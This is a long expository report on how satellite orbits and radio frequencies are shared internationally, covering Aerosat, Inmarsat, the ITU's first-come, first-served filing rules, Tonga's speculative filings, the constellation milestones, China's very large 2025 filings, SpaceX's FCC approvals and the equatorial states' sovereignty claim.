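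In 1969 NASA and the European Space Research Organisation (ESRO) began discussing a joint experimental system at a cost of about $120 million. European airlines operated more than half of transatlantic flights, and European governments wanted to help develop the technology from the start, which they had been unable to do in Intelsat. They also had leverage, because any operational system would need standards from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, and ten of the 27 members of its Council could block those standards. The Europeans and Canada implied that they would block a purely American system.

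In November 1971 ESRO and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed on a draft under which they would jointly own four satellites, two over the Atlantic and two over the Pacific, costing $125 million to $142 million. Each side would have one vote on the governing council, and therefore a veto. Europe would pay half the cost and receive half the industrial contracts, while the United States expected to use about two-thirds of the capacity.

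The White House's Office of Telecommunications Policy opposed the draft. It wanted a private company to own the American share and lease circuits to the FAA, and it rejected guaranteed contracts for Europe. It also preferred one system for both ships and aircraft. Others in the administration feared giving away American technology. Henry Kissinger, the President's national security adviser, supported the draft on 22 November but had turned against it by 9 February 1972. Sebesta links the reversal to a wider American retreat from space cooperation with Europe.

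The partners signed a smaller agreement in August 1974. It covered two satellites over the Atlantic, with Comsat and ESRO each owning 47% and Canada 6%. The FAA would rent circuits from Comsat, repaying Comsat's investment over time. Contracts would still reflect each partner's contribution. At American insistence, the agreement also made the programme conditional on funds being available.

A year later, the FAA reported that estimated costs were about double those it had discussed with Congress in 1974. Under a revised plan, the American government would supply the rockets and start paying rent two years early. The plan kept the project going until 1977, when the appropriations committees in Congress refused to fund more than a feasibility study. The partners took until 1982 to dismantle the organisation.

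By 1977 the original case for Aerosat had weakened. After oil prices rose sharply, an ICAO planning group expected Atlantic traffic to fall by 10% in 1974 and not recover before 1978. The United States had cancelled its supersonic airliner, which Aerosat's planners had expected to use the system heavily. Short-wave radio had improved, and new navigation equipment let pilots determine their positions more accurately. The American military was also developing GPS.

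Airlines would eventually have had to pay for Aerosat through fees and new aircraft equipment, but they had little part in setting its requirements. Whalen, in *Aerosat, A Case Study of Failure*, attributes the cancellation to their feeling that nobody had consulted them. An official review in 1981 concluded that Aerosat had failed mainly because nobody could show it was worth its cost. Sebesta considers this too simple, given the political conflicts. The conflicts did cause much of the delay. If the partners had signed in 1971, they could have ordered satellites before the oil crisis, though the airlines might still have declined to use them.

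### Dependence, cost and demand

The United States and the Soviet Union could each have launched maritime satellites alone, but both gained from a common system, Inmarsat. Most potential customers were ships registered in other countries, and a distress system becomes more useful as more ships and shore stations join it. Intersputnik's smaller members needed the Soviet Union much more than it needed them. In Aerosat, Europe needed American rockets and the FAA needed European votes in ICAO, but neither needed the other enough to continue once demand for the satellites was in doubt.

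Inmarsat's members could start with leased satellites and adjust their investments as traffic developed. The Aerosat partners had to finance new satellites years before an operational service could earn any revenue, and the American share depended on annual decisions by Congress. Inmarsat also had closer ties to its users, because its Council had to keep consulting shipowners, seafarers and other customers. Ships in mid-ocean had few other good ways to communicate.

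Inmarsat is strong evidence that rival powers can share a system. Its convention took effect five months before Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, and the United States and the Soviet Union both remained members through the tense years that followed. But the system gave neither a decisive advantage over the other, and both kept separate military satellites, so Inmarsat is a weaker precedent for including China in a joint project to build advanced AI.

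Soviet membership of Intelsat was more difficult even in the 1980s. When Intelsat's leaders held talks with Moscow, American officials worried about technology transfer. Intelsat's deputy director general, Jose Luis Alegrett, answered that membership would give the Soviet Union one Assembly vote and a return on its investment, but no staff quota and no automatic access to Intelsat's activities, according to *Soviet Space Cooperation with Intelsat*. In March 1985 he said the cooperation memorandum under discussion contained "no talk about membership", the Los Angeles Times reported in *The Soviets will not join Intelsat at the present* (1985).

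## Claiming orbits and frequencies by filing first

Governments had to claim orbits and frequencies for Intelsat, Intersputnik and Inmarsat through the ITU. In the bands without reserved national shares, governments that file later have to protect earlier filers' networks from interference. The ITU calls this "first come, first served".

### One network from filing to registration

Suppose a Kenyan company wants to operate a geostationary satellite at 50° east from March 2031, in a band without reserved shares. The ITU's guide to its rules, as they stood after its 2015 radio conference, sets out the steps required.

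The company cannot file for itself, so in March 2027 it asks the Kenyan government to file. The government sends the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau a coordination request giving the orbital position, the frequencies, the signal power and the area the satellite will serve. Before 2015, Kenya would have had to send a general description at least six months before requesting coordination. The Bureau now prepares that description from the request. The date the Bureau receives the complete request fixes Kenya's place in the queue and starts a seven-year time limit.

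The Bureau checks that ITU members have allocated these frequencies to this kind of service. It then works out which other networks the satellite might affect, publishes the request, and names the governments responsible for those networks. Those governments have four months to agree or to send technical reasons for objecting. In some cases, including those that involve ground-based radio, a government that does not answer in time counts as unaffected. This rule does not apply to neighbouring geostationary networks.

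Kenya now has to coordinate with the governments that filed before it. Suppose India operates a satellite 2 degrees to the west, and France has filed for a position 1 degree to the east but has not ordered a satellite. Kenya must deal with both. Engineers calculate how much of each satellite's signal would reach the other network's antennas, and Kenya might offer to reduce its power, narrow its beam or give up part of the band. India and France also have a duty to help find a solution, which the ITU says is meant to ease the newcomer's entry. But the rules do not specify how much an earlier filer must concede, so France can bargain to protect a satellite it may never launch.

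Kenya can notify the Bureau of its final frequency assignments up to three years before the satellite enters service. By then, Kenya must have named the manufacturer and the launch company and given the dates of both contracts. The Bureau checks the assignments against the international frequency table and confirms that Kenya has completed coordination. If everything is in order, the Bureau enters the assignments in the Master Register.

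If France still refuses to agree, the Bureau returns the notice. In some circumstances Kenya can resubmit it and obtain a conditional entry. Kenya's satellite may then operate, but if it interferes with the French network, Kenya must stop the interference. An earlier filer can therefore weaken a newcomer's legal position but cannot keep the newcomer's satellite out of orbit.

By the last deadline, in March 2034, seven years after the Bureau received the request, Kenya must have brought the assignments into use. This requires a satellite that can transmit or receive on the notified frequencies to stay at 50° east for 90 days in a row, and Kenya must report the stay within 30 days of the end of that period. If Kenya misses the deadline, it loses its claim and has to file again behind everyone who filed in the meantime.

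### What registration is worth

Once Kenya has an entry in the Master Register, other governments must take its assignments into account when planning their own, and later filers must coordinate with it. Kenya decides which company may use the assignments and can charge that company, although Kenya does not own the position and, as Rao and Szumilo point out, no market sets a price for it.

The ITU's own sanctions are limited to its records. It can return a notice, cancel a claim or refuse to recognise an assignment, but it cannot fine a government, stop a launch or switch off a transmitter. Losing recognition matters to an operator that needs protection from interference by its neighbours or has to reassure investors, but much less to a government that is willing to cause interference and tolerate some in return.

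Starlink's service in Iran shows the limit of the ITU's power. Iran complained to the ITU that people were using Starlink terminals on its territory without a licence. In 2023 the Radio Regulations Board, 12 elected experts who consider disputed cases, sided with Iran. It called on the United States and Norway, which had filed for Starlink's satellites, to have the terminals disabled, but terminals continued to work in Iran. The Iranian government obviously wanted to control what its citizens could read, but its right to license transmitters on its territory was not in doubt.

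Most operators obey the rules anyway, because interference usually harms both sides. An operator that ignores a neighbour's satellite risks ruining its own signals, and it will need that neighbour's cooperation when either of them replaces a satellite. These are strong reasons for commercial operators to coordinate, but they do not discourage governments from filing for satellites they do not intend to build.

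### Tonga's 16 positions

Between 1988 and 1990 Tonga, a Pacific kingdom of about 100,000 people, filed for 16 geostationary positions over Asia and the Pacific. It had no satellites, and its own traffic could not have filled even one. Matt Nilson, an American satellite executive living in Tonga, had proposed the idea to the king. A private company known as Tongasat, whose main owners included the king's daughter, managed the positions and planned to lease them to foreign operators. The operators wanted them because satellites there could link Asia with North America.

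Intelsat objected that Tonga was speculating in a resource meant for countries with a real need for it. The ITU's principles supported this objection, because a government was supposed to file only for its actual requirements. But the ITU's registration board examined technical data and had no practical way to reject a filing for its motive. Tonga could also reply that richer countries filed for more positions than they used. Tonga differed from them mainly in being open about its plan to collect rent.

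The dispute ended in a 1991 compromise in which Tonga gave up ten of the positions and kept six. It leased one to Unicom, a company in Colorado, and offered the others for about $2 million a year each. Another American company, Rimsat, later operated Russian satellites from Tongan positions.

In 1993 an Indonesian company moved a satellite to 134° east, an orbital position Tonga claimed. The ITU could not remove the satellite, so the two countries had to negotiate a settlement.

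At $2 million a year each, the original 16 positions would have brought in $32 million annually, although Tonga had paid nothing for them. The prospect of such profits gave every government a reason to file for more positions than it needed. Tonga's supporters could see the leases as a rare case of a poor country profiting from the orbit, but the method worked only for a country that moved early, and much of the benefit went to a private company. Operators did use some of Tonga's positions, which was better than holding them for a wealthy country's abandoned plans.

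### Measures against paper satellites

Tonga was one of many governments that filed for networks they might never build. In the 1990s a filing cost little and gave a government the right to be consulted by everyone who filed after it. The ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau fell years behind in examining requests, and operators with real satellites had to negotiate over satellites that existed only on paper.

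In 1994 the ITU's supreme conference, meeting in Kyoto, called for a review of the whole procedure. According to the ITU, its members then introduced several measures:

- In 1997 they required governments to identify the satellite's manufacturer and launch provider, with contract dates, or lose the filing. The ITU calls this "administrative due diligence".
- They introduced fees for filings received after 7 November 1998. Later conferences told the Bureau to cancel a filing if the government did not pay. Each country gets one free filing a year.
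- In 2012 they adopted the 90-day rule for geostationary satellites, which prevents an operator from claiming a position by briefly passing through it.
- In 2015 they told the Bureau to investigate when reliable information suggested that a government had not brought an assignment into use.

The measures made it harder to maintain a filing for a paper satellite indefinitely, but they did little to discourage governments from submitting one. Due diligence information is not required until the end of the seven years, so a filing with no manufacturer can hold a place in the queue for most of that time. Fees may deter a casual applicant, but they cannot exceed the cost of processing, which is small compared with the millions of dollars a year that a position could earn. An operator without a satellite can also satisfy the 90-day rule by renting an old one and keeping it at the position for three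 months.

The Bureau reduced its backlog during the 2000s. The new rules probably helped, but the Bureau had also simplified its procedures, and many planned satellite businesses had failed around 2000, so the causes are hard to separate.

### Milestones for constellations

The same problem was larger in low orbit. A constellation may need thousands of satellites, but under the seven-year rule a government could bring an entire filing into use with one satellite. ITU's *Resolution 35 (WRC-19)* (2019) notes that since 2011 the organization had received filings for systems of hundreds to thousands of satellites. It also accepts that a shortage of launches, among other things, could make it impossible to complete a large system in seven years.

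They therefore gave operators more time but added deadlines along the way. An operator must still have its first satellite in use within seven years of filing. As ITU's *Non geostationary satellite systems* explains, it must then deploy 10% of the constellation within nine years of filing, 50% within 12 and all of it within 14. These deployment milestones apply only to certain frequency bands and services.

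A government that misses a milestone keeps part of its filing. It must reduce the planned constellation to ten times the number of satellites it has deployed if it misses the first milestone, twice that number if it misses the second, or the number deployed if it misses the third. For example, a government that filed for 1,000 satellites and has 40 in orbit at the first milestone must cut the filing to 400, but it keeps its original place in the queue for those 400.

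The ITU publishes a list of constellations that are subject to the milestones. In April 2025, 12 of the entries had a result for the first milestone. Seven had met it and five had missed it. The table shows some of these entries, and one whose first milestone was still to come.

| Filing | Filed by | Satellites notified | Satellites deployed | 10% milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEAM-1 | Norway | 4,408 | 442 | Met |
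| L5 | United Kingdom | 2,692 | 279 | Met |
| MCSAT LEO | France | 774 | 77 | Met |
| 3ECOM-1 | Liechtenstein | 288 | 1 | Missed, with a special provision applied |
| COMMSTELLATION | Canada | 118 | 1 | Missed |
| AST-NG-NC-QV | France | 5,538 | 1 | Due August 2025 |

Most operators that met the target did so narrowly. According to ITU's *Special Section RES35/22 MOD-1*, another Norwegian filing, STEAM-2B, needed 158 satellites for its first milestone and had 159. Norway's STEAM filings cover Starlink, which already had thousands of satellites in orbit, so these figures probably reflect how many satellites Norway chose to declare under each filing rather than the fleet's size.

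The milestones therefore do reveal constellations that nobody is building, but only after nine years. Until then, an operator can hold a large claim with very few satellites. France, in the last row of the table, had kept a claim for 5,538 satellites valid with only one satellite.

In 2023 the members tightened the rules again. They limited how far satellites could stray from the orbits in the filing and added provisions for constellations that change after passing the last milestone.

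### China's filings for 193,428 satellites

In the last week of December 2025, Chinese organisations filed for about 203,000 satellites in 14 constellations, according to Chinascope's *China Submits Record 203,000 Satellite Applications to ITU*. More than 95% of them belonged to two constellations, CTC-1 and CTC-2, with 96,714 satellites each. The new Institute of Radio Spectrum Utilization and Technological Innovation, in the Xiong'an New Area near Beijing, filed for both. A Serbian news item, *Kina rezervisala 244.000 orbit, SpaceX drži 10.653 satelita* (2026), reported that the institute was founded only a day before the filings.

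The institute has official connections. China in Space's *Chinese Constellation Operators Submit Plans for Almost 200,000 New Satellites* lists the institute's partners, including the state radio monitoring centre and the company behind Guowang, one of China's main broadband constellations. Accounts of the satellites' purpose differ. One university involved in the institute described its work in terms of airspace security and detection, while TechSpot reported that the filings were for mobile satellite services.

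TechSpot reported that China had requested coordination for CTC-1 but had submitted only advance information for CTC-2. Under the ITU's rules, a network that needs coordination gets its place in the queue from its coordination request. CTC-2 may therefore have a weaker claim than its size suggests, and its deadlines may run from a later date.

If Resolution 35 covers the frequencies in question, the deadlines for CTC-1 are as follows.

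| Deadline | Requirement | Satellites in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| December 2032 | First satellite in use | 1 |
| December 2034 | 10% | 9,671 |
| December 2037 | 50% | 48,357 |
| December 2039 | 100% | 96,714 |

The ITU counts the two, five and seven years from the end of the seven-year period, but China in Space counts them from the filing, which would bring the first milestone forward to December 2027.

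To meet the first milestone for CTC-1 alone, China would have to launch almost 1,100 satellites a year on average for nine years. In 2025, it launched fewer than 200 for all its large constellations. China in Space's *Chinese News Outlets Say Giant Constellation Filing Is Lawful* estimates that building both CTC constellations would take at least a century, even with all of China's existing and planned satellite factories. That estimate is pessimistic because it assumes no further growth in capacity, but nobody has shown how China could complete either constellation by 2039.

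The filer could still gain from asking for far too many satellites. If it had 1,000 CTC-1 satellites in orbit in December 2034, it would have to reduce the filing to 10,000, but those 10,000 would keep their priority from 2025.

Chinese state media defended the filings as lawful long-term planning and pointed out that Rwanda had filed for 327,230 satellites in 2021. No satellite from that filing has reached orbit. De Selding reported in *Kepler Communications, through Germany, registers 114,852-satellite S-band LEO constellation at ITU* that a Canadian company had also made a similar claim through the German government.

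### Were there another 244,000 in June 2026?

In June 2026 several outlets reported a Chinese claim to 244,000 satellites. *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU* (Forrester, 2026) described it as a single filing. SatNews (2026) took the figure from an analysis by the technology site Wccftech and identified no new filing.

The 244,000 figure is almost certainly a recount of existing plans. By China in Space's count, plans for six large Chinese constellations already totaled 50,730 satellites before the December filings. Adding the 193,428 from CTC-1 and CTC-2 gives 244,158. The Serbian item also discussed the two CTC filings as part of the 244,000. Another filing for 244,000 in June would have brought China's total close to half a million, and none of these outlets reported that.

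SatNews also exaggerated the effect of the filings when it wrote that "Beijing holds the keys" to the frequencies that Western companies would need. China has to coordinate CTC-1 with everyone who filed before it, including the governments that filed for Starlink. Later filers have to coordinate with China, but they can still obtain conditional entries in the Master Register if the talks fail. The filings can delay a newcomer and weaken its bargaining position, but they cannot legally keep it out of low orbit.

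### SpaceX's applications in the United States

An American company needs both an FCC licence and an ITU filing by the US government. The FCC decides whether the company may operate under American law. Its approval does not bind other countries or give the company a place in the ITU's queue.

In January 2026 the FCC allowed SpaceX to launch another 7,500 second-generation Starlink satellites, for a total of 15,000, according to SatNews (2026). The commission deferred a decision on 14,988 more, which SpaceX wanted to place mostly above 600 km. By June SpaceX had also applied for 100,000 third-generation satellites.

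The second approval was for satellites that would serve as data centres for AI. SpaceX applied on 30 January 2026 to launch up to one million of them, according to a public notice from the FCC (2026). In its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), SpaceX argued that solar power and the ease of radiating heat into space would help meet the growing demand for AI computing. Slashdot's *SpaceX Wins FCC Approval To Deploy 1 Million Orbital Data Center Satellites* (2026) reported that Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society opposed the application.

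The FCC approved SpaceX's million-satellite constellation on 25 November 2026. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* reports that the commission added restrictions on frequencies and safeguards against interference. According to Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, SpaceX must launch one satellite by November 2033, 10% of the total by November 2035, half by November 2038 and the rest by November 2040. These intervals match those in Resolution 35.

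SpaceX had 10,653 active satellites in June 2026, by SatNews's count. To meet the 10% deadline, it would have to launch an average of about 11,000 data centres a year, slightly more than that entire fleet. SpaceX is much closer to being able to do this than China is to completing CTC-1 and CTC-2, because it has reusable rockets and long experience mass-producing satellites. But it has also obtained permission for far more than it can currently build, and one satellite will be enough to keep that permission until 2035.

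The approval also exposed a gap in the rules. Astronomers warned that the satellites would spoil observations of the night sky, and the Secure World Foundation, which studies the sustainable use of space, wanted a review of the effects of so many launches and re-entries. The FCC answered that harm to astronomy and the environment was outside its jurisdiction. The ITU's radio rules deal with interference between signals and do not limit the number of satellites in an orbit. Several companies want orbits that follow the line between day and night, where satellites have almost constant sunlight. Physical crowding there could become a problem even if the satellites' signals never interfere.

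### The case for first come, first served

The ITU's main argument for the rule is efficiency. Positions go to countries that have a use for them, and operators can fill gaps as demand appears. A plan that reserved every position in advance would leave those assigned to countries without satellites idle. It would also fix the number of positions based on the technology available when it was written, although better equipment allows satellites to operate closer together.

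The procedure also benefits investors. A company about to spend several hundred million dollars on a satellite can find out which networks have priority over its own, and it knows that later arrivals will have to protect its network from interference. No international body has to judge whether a television service in Brazil deserves an orbital position more than a data network in Canada.

Some evidence suggests that the rule puts commercial satellites where customers are. Rao and Szumilo found that the number of commercial geostationary satellites at each longitude rose roughly in proportion to the income of the people who could receive a signal from there. A model based on positions in 2012 also predicted those in 2021 well. But this is evidence of efficiency only in a narrow sense. Rao and Szumilo measured demand by income, so a position over many poor people counts as having little demand,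 and their data leave out those who gave up because others had filed first.

### The case against it

The strongest objection to the rule is that it is unfair. All governments may file, but those with rockets, satellite manufacturers and rich customers could use the rule decades before the others. By the time a poorer country can afford a satellite, it may have to fit its network around dozens of earlier ones. Its delegates can cite the ITU constitution's commitment to equitable access, but an earlier filing date counts for more in an ordinary coordination dispute.

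China now makes a version of this argument. Days before the CTC filings, a Chinese representative complained at an informal UN Security Council meeting that Starlink was taking up orbits and frequencies. China in Space reported that commentators in China suggested the filings might be intended to force a debate about the first-come rule. *The 200,000-Satellite Filing* (Grey, 2026), a legal commentary, instead presented them as a state exploiting a commercial loophole. Both explanations fit what China did, because a very large filing demonstrates the weakness of the rule and also gives China a strong position if the rule survives.

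The rule also encourages governments to file defensively, because filing is cheap and a rival's claim will take precedence if they wait. If every country acts on this reasoning, the queue fills with plans that nobody expects to carry out. Forrester reported that Hu Haiying, who runs the Chinese constellation Qianfan, told Chinese media that orbits and frequencies were "non-renewable" and running out quickly. Frequencies are not literally non-renewable, since operators can reuse one once a satellite stops transmitting, but the belief that they are is enough to set off a rush.

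Companies can also choose which government files for them. Starlink has filed through Norway as well as the United States, and Kepler through Germany. This can be a legitimate business decision, but a country with cautious rules may lose operators to one that files whatever they ask for. Tonga once offered orbital positions to foreign companies in a similar way.

On balance, ordering claims by date is easier to justify than letting governments hold them on such easy terms. Some rule has to settle conflicts between networks, and the date of filing is easy to verify. Most of the abuses arise because a government can file for almost any number of satellites, pay only the processing costs and wait nine years before it has to show substantial progress. The ITU could change those terms and still order claims by date. That would reduce hoarding but would not help countries that have no satellites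 to file for.

### Proposed reforms

The next World Radiocommunication Conference, where governments can amend the Radio Regulations, will meet in Shanghai in 2027. Technical groups are preparing ITU studies for it. One is about equitable access to certain bands for satellite services. Others cover unauthorised ground terminals (the problem Iran raised) and interference with radio astronomy from large numbers of satellites.

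These are narrower than a general reform of first come, first served. By agreeing on equitable access to a few bands, the conference could test the idea where fewer operators have invested heavily. Changing the rules for bands that Starlink and its competitors already use would be much harder, because the governments behind those systems would have to accept weaker rights for satellites already in orbit.

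A simpler reform would make large claims more expensive. The ITU could require governments to pay a deposit for each satellite, refundable on deployment, or to show a manufacturing contract much earlier. At $1,000 per satellite, the deposit for a filing the size of CTC-1 would be about $97 million. A deposit would deter speculation, but it would fall hardest on poor countries unless the ITU exempted small networks. ITU members would also have to depart from the principle that fees only cover the organization's costs.

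Other proposals rely on national regulators to do what the ITU cannot. Rao and Szumilo cite recent work on making access to a country's market depend on an operator's conduct in orbit. The approach is modelled on shipping, where port authorities can inspect and detain a foreign vessel that breaks safety rules. A satellite broadband company needs permission to sell its service in each country, so a country with a large market could refuse a company that ignored its coordination agreements. The United States used similar leverage to push Intelsat toward privatisation. The weakness is that the power belongs to countries with valuable markets. Iran had the right to refuse Starlink but could not enforce its refusal.

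Some space lawyers want to go beyond radio regulation and create a regular conference of the parties to the Outer Space Treaty, which does not provide for one. It would resemble the annual meetings under the UN climate convention. The parties could agree on what existing duties mean in practice, such as how Article IX's duty to show "due regard" for other states applies to a constellation of a million satellites. General treaty law gives weight to an interpretation that all the parties agree on, so they could clarify the treaty without amending it.

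The parties could also give the conference its own voting rules, which might avoid the deadlocks in COPUOS. If it decided everything by consensus, it would probably have the same problems as COPUOS with different members. But a majority could not impose a new obligation on a state that refused it, and the countries with the largest constellations would have the most to lose from accepting one. The conference may be most useful for questions that the ITU and national regulators both consider outside their remit, such as crowding and damage to astronomy.

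Governments have begun to extend the filing system to the Moon, and ten countries have already filed for networks on or around it. In November 2026, the ITU's supreme conference in Doha adopted a lunar resolution submitted by China, Russia and Brazil. It supports studies of the frequencies that missions will need and of ways to prevent interference. The ITU expects members meeting in Shanghai to consider rules based on these studies. The Chinese news report *我国主导推动ITU通过月球探索决议 频谱治理开启新篇章* (2026) stresses that the resolution gives no country exclusive use of any frequency band.

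## Reserved shares and the equatorial states' claim

Developing countries objected that under the first-come, first-served rule they could not reserve a place for a satellite they might afford decades later, because a claim lapsed if no satellite followed in time. They also expected to need more advanced and expensive equipment to fit into the gaps richer countries left.

They also doubted that the early users would ever leave. *International Regulation of Satellite Telecommunications After the Space WARC* (Smith, 1989) explains that an operator could keep a registration indefinitely by replacing each old satellite with one that had the same characteristics. Smith, a lawyer who served on the American delegations to the main conferences on the subject, adds that operators rarely did this because they wanted newer designs, which they had to negotiate for again.

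The complaint dated from the early years of satellites. At the ITU's 1963 conference, Algeria, Kuwait and Egypt called for worldwide plans to share out the frequencies for space. Richer countries answered that nobody would finance a satellite system without a secure registration, and they prevailed. In 1947 the United States had itself wanted the ITU to plan much of the radio spectrum, but that effort failed because governments asked for far more frequencies than existed.

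There was little evidence that the existing rules had caused harm. In the early 1980s the ITU asked its members whether its procedures had caused them difficulty. Thirty-five replied, and only France, India and Mexico reported any. Britain cited these replies in defence of the rules. *The New World Satellite Order* (1986), a report on the ITU's 1985 conference, attributed most of India's trouble to Intelsat's rules on separate systems, not to the ITU. But most developing countries had never tried to register a satellite, so the survey could not show whether their fears about the future were justified.

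### The Bogotá Declaration

Colombia went further at the UN in 1975 with a more radical answer, claiming sovereignty over the part of the geostationary orbit above its territory. In December 1976 representatives of Colombia, Congo, Ecuador, Indonesia, Kenya, Uganda and Zaire signed a joint declaration in Bogotá making the same claim. Brazil's representative signed as an observer, according to *SPS International Agreements*, a study of the law on solar power satellites.

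The full text of the *Declaration of the First Meeting of Equatorial Countries* (1976) is in the space law collection of JAXA, the Japanese space agency. Under its terms, anyone who wanted to keep a satellite above one of these countries would need that country's permission and have to obey its laws. Satellites already there had acquired no rights. Other satellites could pass through freely, and the parts of the orbit above the open sea would be the common heritage of mankind.

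The signatories first argued that the orbit exists only because of the Earth's gravity, and therefore belongs to the Earth and not to outer space. Smith objects that other forces also act on a satellite, and that the gravity comes from the mass of the whole planet, not just the countries on the equator. The signatories' reasoning would also imply that the Moon belongs to the Earth, since the Earth's gravity keeps it in orbit too.

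A defender of the equatorial states' claim could argue from geometry instead. A satellite can stay above a fixed point only if that point is on the equator, so it resembles a radio station on a country's soil more than a passing spacecraft. The signatories made this comparison when they explained why a satellite should need their permission. This argument is better, but the satellite is nearly 36,000 km above the country and has an equally steady view of a third of the Earth's surface.

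The signatories also called the orbit a natural resource, as ITU members had done in their 1973 convention, and cited two UN resolutions on each state's permanent sovereignty over its natural resources. Those resolutions protect a state's control of the resources it has, but they don't establish that the orbit is one of them, so the claim to sovereignty still depends on the argument from gravity. The 1973 convention also fit this claim poorly, because its members had called the orbit a limited resource to justify access for all countries.

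The signatories also argued that the Outer Space Treaty's ban on national appropriation did not apply to the geostationary orbit, because the UN's space committee had never agreed where outer space begins. But uncertainty about the lower edge of space does not extend to everything above it. The signatories also contradicted themselves by allowing other satellites to pass through "their outer space". Many of those satellites fly far below the geostationary orbit, so this wording implied that outer space begins below that orbit.

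The equatorial states' strongest argument was about fairness and did not depend on physics. They said that the industrialised powers had drafted the 1967 treaty when developing countries lacked scientific advice, and had since carried out a "technological partition" of the orbit while forbidding anyone to own it. Smith answers that, legally, using a position is different from owning it, and every state has the same right to use one first. This answers the charge of appropriation, but not the complaint that only a few states could exercise that right.

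However, the remedy did not follow from the complaint, because it would have moved control from countries with rockets to countries on the equator. Bolivia and Chad, which had no rockets and were not on the equator, would still have needed another country's permission.

### What became of the claim

*SPS International Agreements* records that the equatorial states soon declared that an ITU conference's decisions on satellite positions did not bind them. The space powers rejected the claim. In 1982 the equatorial states tried to have their particular needs recognised in the ITU's convention, but obtained only a reference to "the geographical situation of particular countries". Smith notes that this wording could favour countries far from the equator, which have more trouble using the orbit because satellites appear low in their sky.

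Colombia also tried to apply the claim to a satellite that the United States planned to place above Colombian territory. A Colombian official broke off coordination talks because the Americans would not ask for permission, and the United States launched the satellite in 1983 anyway.

At the ITU's 1985 conference, Colombia presented its claim to sovereignty as a principle for planning the orbit. The dispute took up a month of the conference, which lasted less than six weeks. In the working group, only Somalia, which had not signed the declaration, supported Colombia, Ecuador and Kenya. The ITU's Secretary-General advised that the subject was not on the agenda, and the conference declared that it had no competence to decide it.

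Delegates did vote on a related proposal to base any plan on "appropriate technical, economic, and legal factors". It lost by 31 votes to 16, and most developing countries abstained. Smith interprets the result as a rejection of the sovereignty claim, because many delegates suspected that "legal factors" was a way of bringing it back. A vote on such a vague phrase is weak evidence of what they thought about sovereignty. The equatorial states' lack of allies in the earlier debate is stronger evidence. Most developing countries were not on the equator and had nothing to gain from the claim.

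Colombia restated its position at the start of the 1988 conference and then did not pursue it further. The claim still has supporters in equatorial countries, but operators do not ask those countries for permission.

### The broadcasting plans

Other developing countries wanted the ITU to reserve a share of the orbit for every member. They had an early success with satellites that transmit television directly to small home dishes. In 1977 ITU members adopted a plan for these satellites in Europe, Africa, Asia and Oceania, under which a country's rights did not depend on when it launched. The plan had 34 orbital positions, 6 degrees apart, and countries far enough from each other could share one. Most countries received frequencies for four or five channels, but the Soviet Union received 65 and Australia 36.

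This was relatively easy to agree on because nobody yet operated such a satellite commercially, so no existing user had to give way. But the planners fixed the technical details so tightly that a country could depart from them only with the consent of every country the change might affect.

Countries in the Americas waited until 1983 to make their own plan, and benefited from better technology and computer models. They allotted 48 positions and 2,114 channels. They allowed a country to operate a different kind of system from the one in the plan for up to 12 years, with a possible two-year extension, if the affected countries agreed. This weakened the argument that a plan must lock in the technology available when members adopt it.

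### What "equitable access" meant

Ordinary communications satellites, which link earth stations, were a harder case because many were already in orbit. In 1979 developing countries won a resolution calling for a conference "to guarantee in practice for all countries equitable access" to the orbit and its frequencies. The richer countries got the resolution qualified so that the conference could use either a plan or "other possible approaches".

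ITU members never defined equitable access, but they changed what it depended on. Under the 1973 convention, countries were to have access according to their needs and the technical facilities at their disposal, so a country without a satellite programme could appear to have no present claim. In 1982 members replaced this wording with a reference to the special needs of developing countries.

The Soviet delegate objected that this would introduce "a degree of inequality in favor of developing countries". Colombia's delegate replied that the aim was a fair balance in the use of a limited resource. Smith sides with Colombia on the narrow legal point, arguing that members had to take developing countries' needs into account but did not have to put them first.

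The change still meant that fewer satellites could fit in the orbit. A country with many scattered villages needs small, cheap antennas on the ground, and these require more powerful satellites, which must be farther apart to avoid interference. On Smith's reading, members had accepted that fair use could be less efficient. They had not said how much efficiency they would give up.

### The compromise of 1985

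The conference met in Geneva in August 1985 with 112 countries present. Most developing countries wanted a plan that gave each member a fixed orbital position in most of the frequencies that communications satellites used. Algeria's delegate wanted it to cover all of them. The United States, Britain, France and Japan refused to include the frequencies that were already in heavy use. The Soviet Union had supported planning beforehand, but it had many satellites of its own and proposed during the conference to limit the plan to little-used bands. Intelsat lobbied the conference to recognize the needs of systems that many countries shared.

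F. S. Pinheiro of Brazil, who chaired the main working group, suggested dividing the frequencies. Each country would receive a reserved share in the "expansion bands", which ITU members had opened to these satellites only in 1979 and where no such satellite was yet operating. In the older bands, governments would keep filing in order, but under improved procedures. In one version, all the countries concerned would negotiate at a joint planning meeting, so that a newcomer would not have to deal with each earlier filer alone.

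The delegates were still deadlocked with a week to go. On 9 September, 59 delegations spoke in a single debate. Indonesia's appeal for the compromise was persuasive because it was a developing country with its own satellites, and most of the others accepted it. Twenty countries entered reservations about the choice of bands. Some thought 800 MHz was too much to reserve, others too little.

Developing countries held a majority of the ITU's equal votes and could have passed a stronger plan. Smith believes they held back because a plan that the satellite powers ignored would have been an illusion. ITU members can enter reservations to an agreement or decline to ratify it, so the countries with satellites in orbit could have carried on as before.

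### Fitting everyone in

Members returned to Geneva in August 1988 to draw up the plan. They aimed for each country's signal to be 26 decibels, or about 400 times, stronger than the total interference reaching it. A computer program from Japan searched for positions that would achieve this.

Many countries then asked for special treatment. Heavy rain weakens signals, so countries with wet climates could justify a satellite high in the sky. More than 20 others asked for the same because of their mountains, although engineers had no agreed way to measure the effect. Spain asked for a satellite at least 30 degrees above the horizon. Each request left the program with fewer solutions.

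Satellite systems that governments had already announced for these bands were a bigger obstacle. Members put them in a separate part of the plan, limited their life to 20 years and required their operators to help accommodate any country that wanted to use its reserved share. A small group of engineers had adjusted positions by hand until every country met the 26-decibel target, but their draft left out the announced systems. When these were included, the computer's results put some countries below 20 decibels. More work by hand left only a few countries short of the target, and the conference chairman kept the plan off the main agenda while those countries negotiated with the ones causing the interference. Members adopted the plan on the last day, with some countries still below 26 decibels. It took effect on 16 March 1990, according to ITU's *Final Acts of the World Administrative Radio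 Conference* (1989).

Developing countries got less in the older bands. Many governments, including those of developing countries, had come to fear that joint planning meetings would add cost and delay. The final rules allowed such meetings only in exceptional cases and made attendance voluntary, so the most valuable frequencies were still allocated first come, first served.

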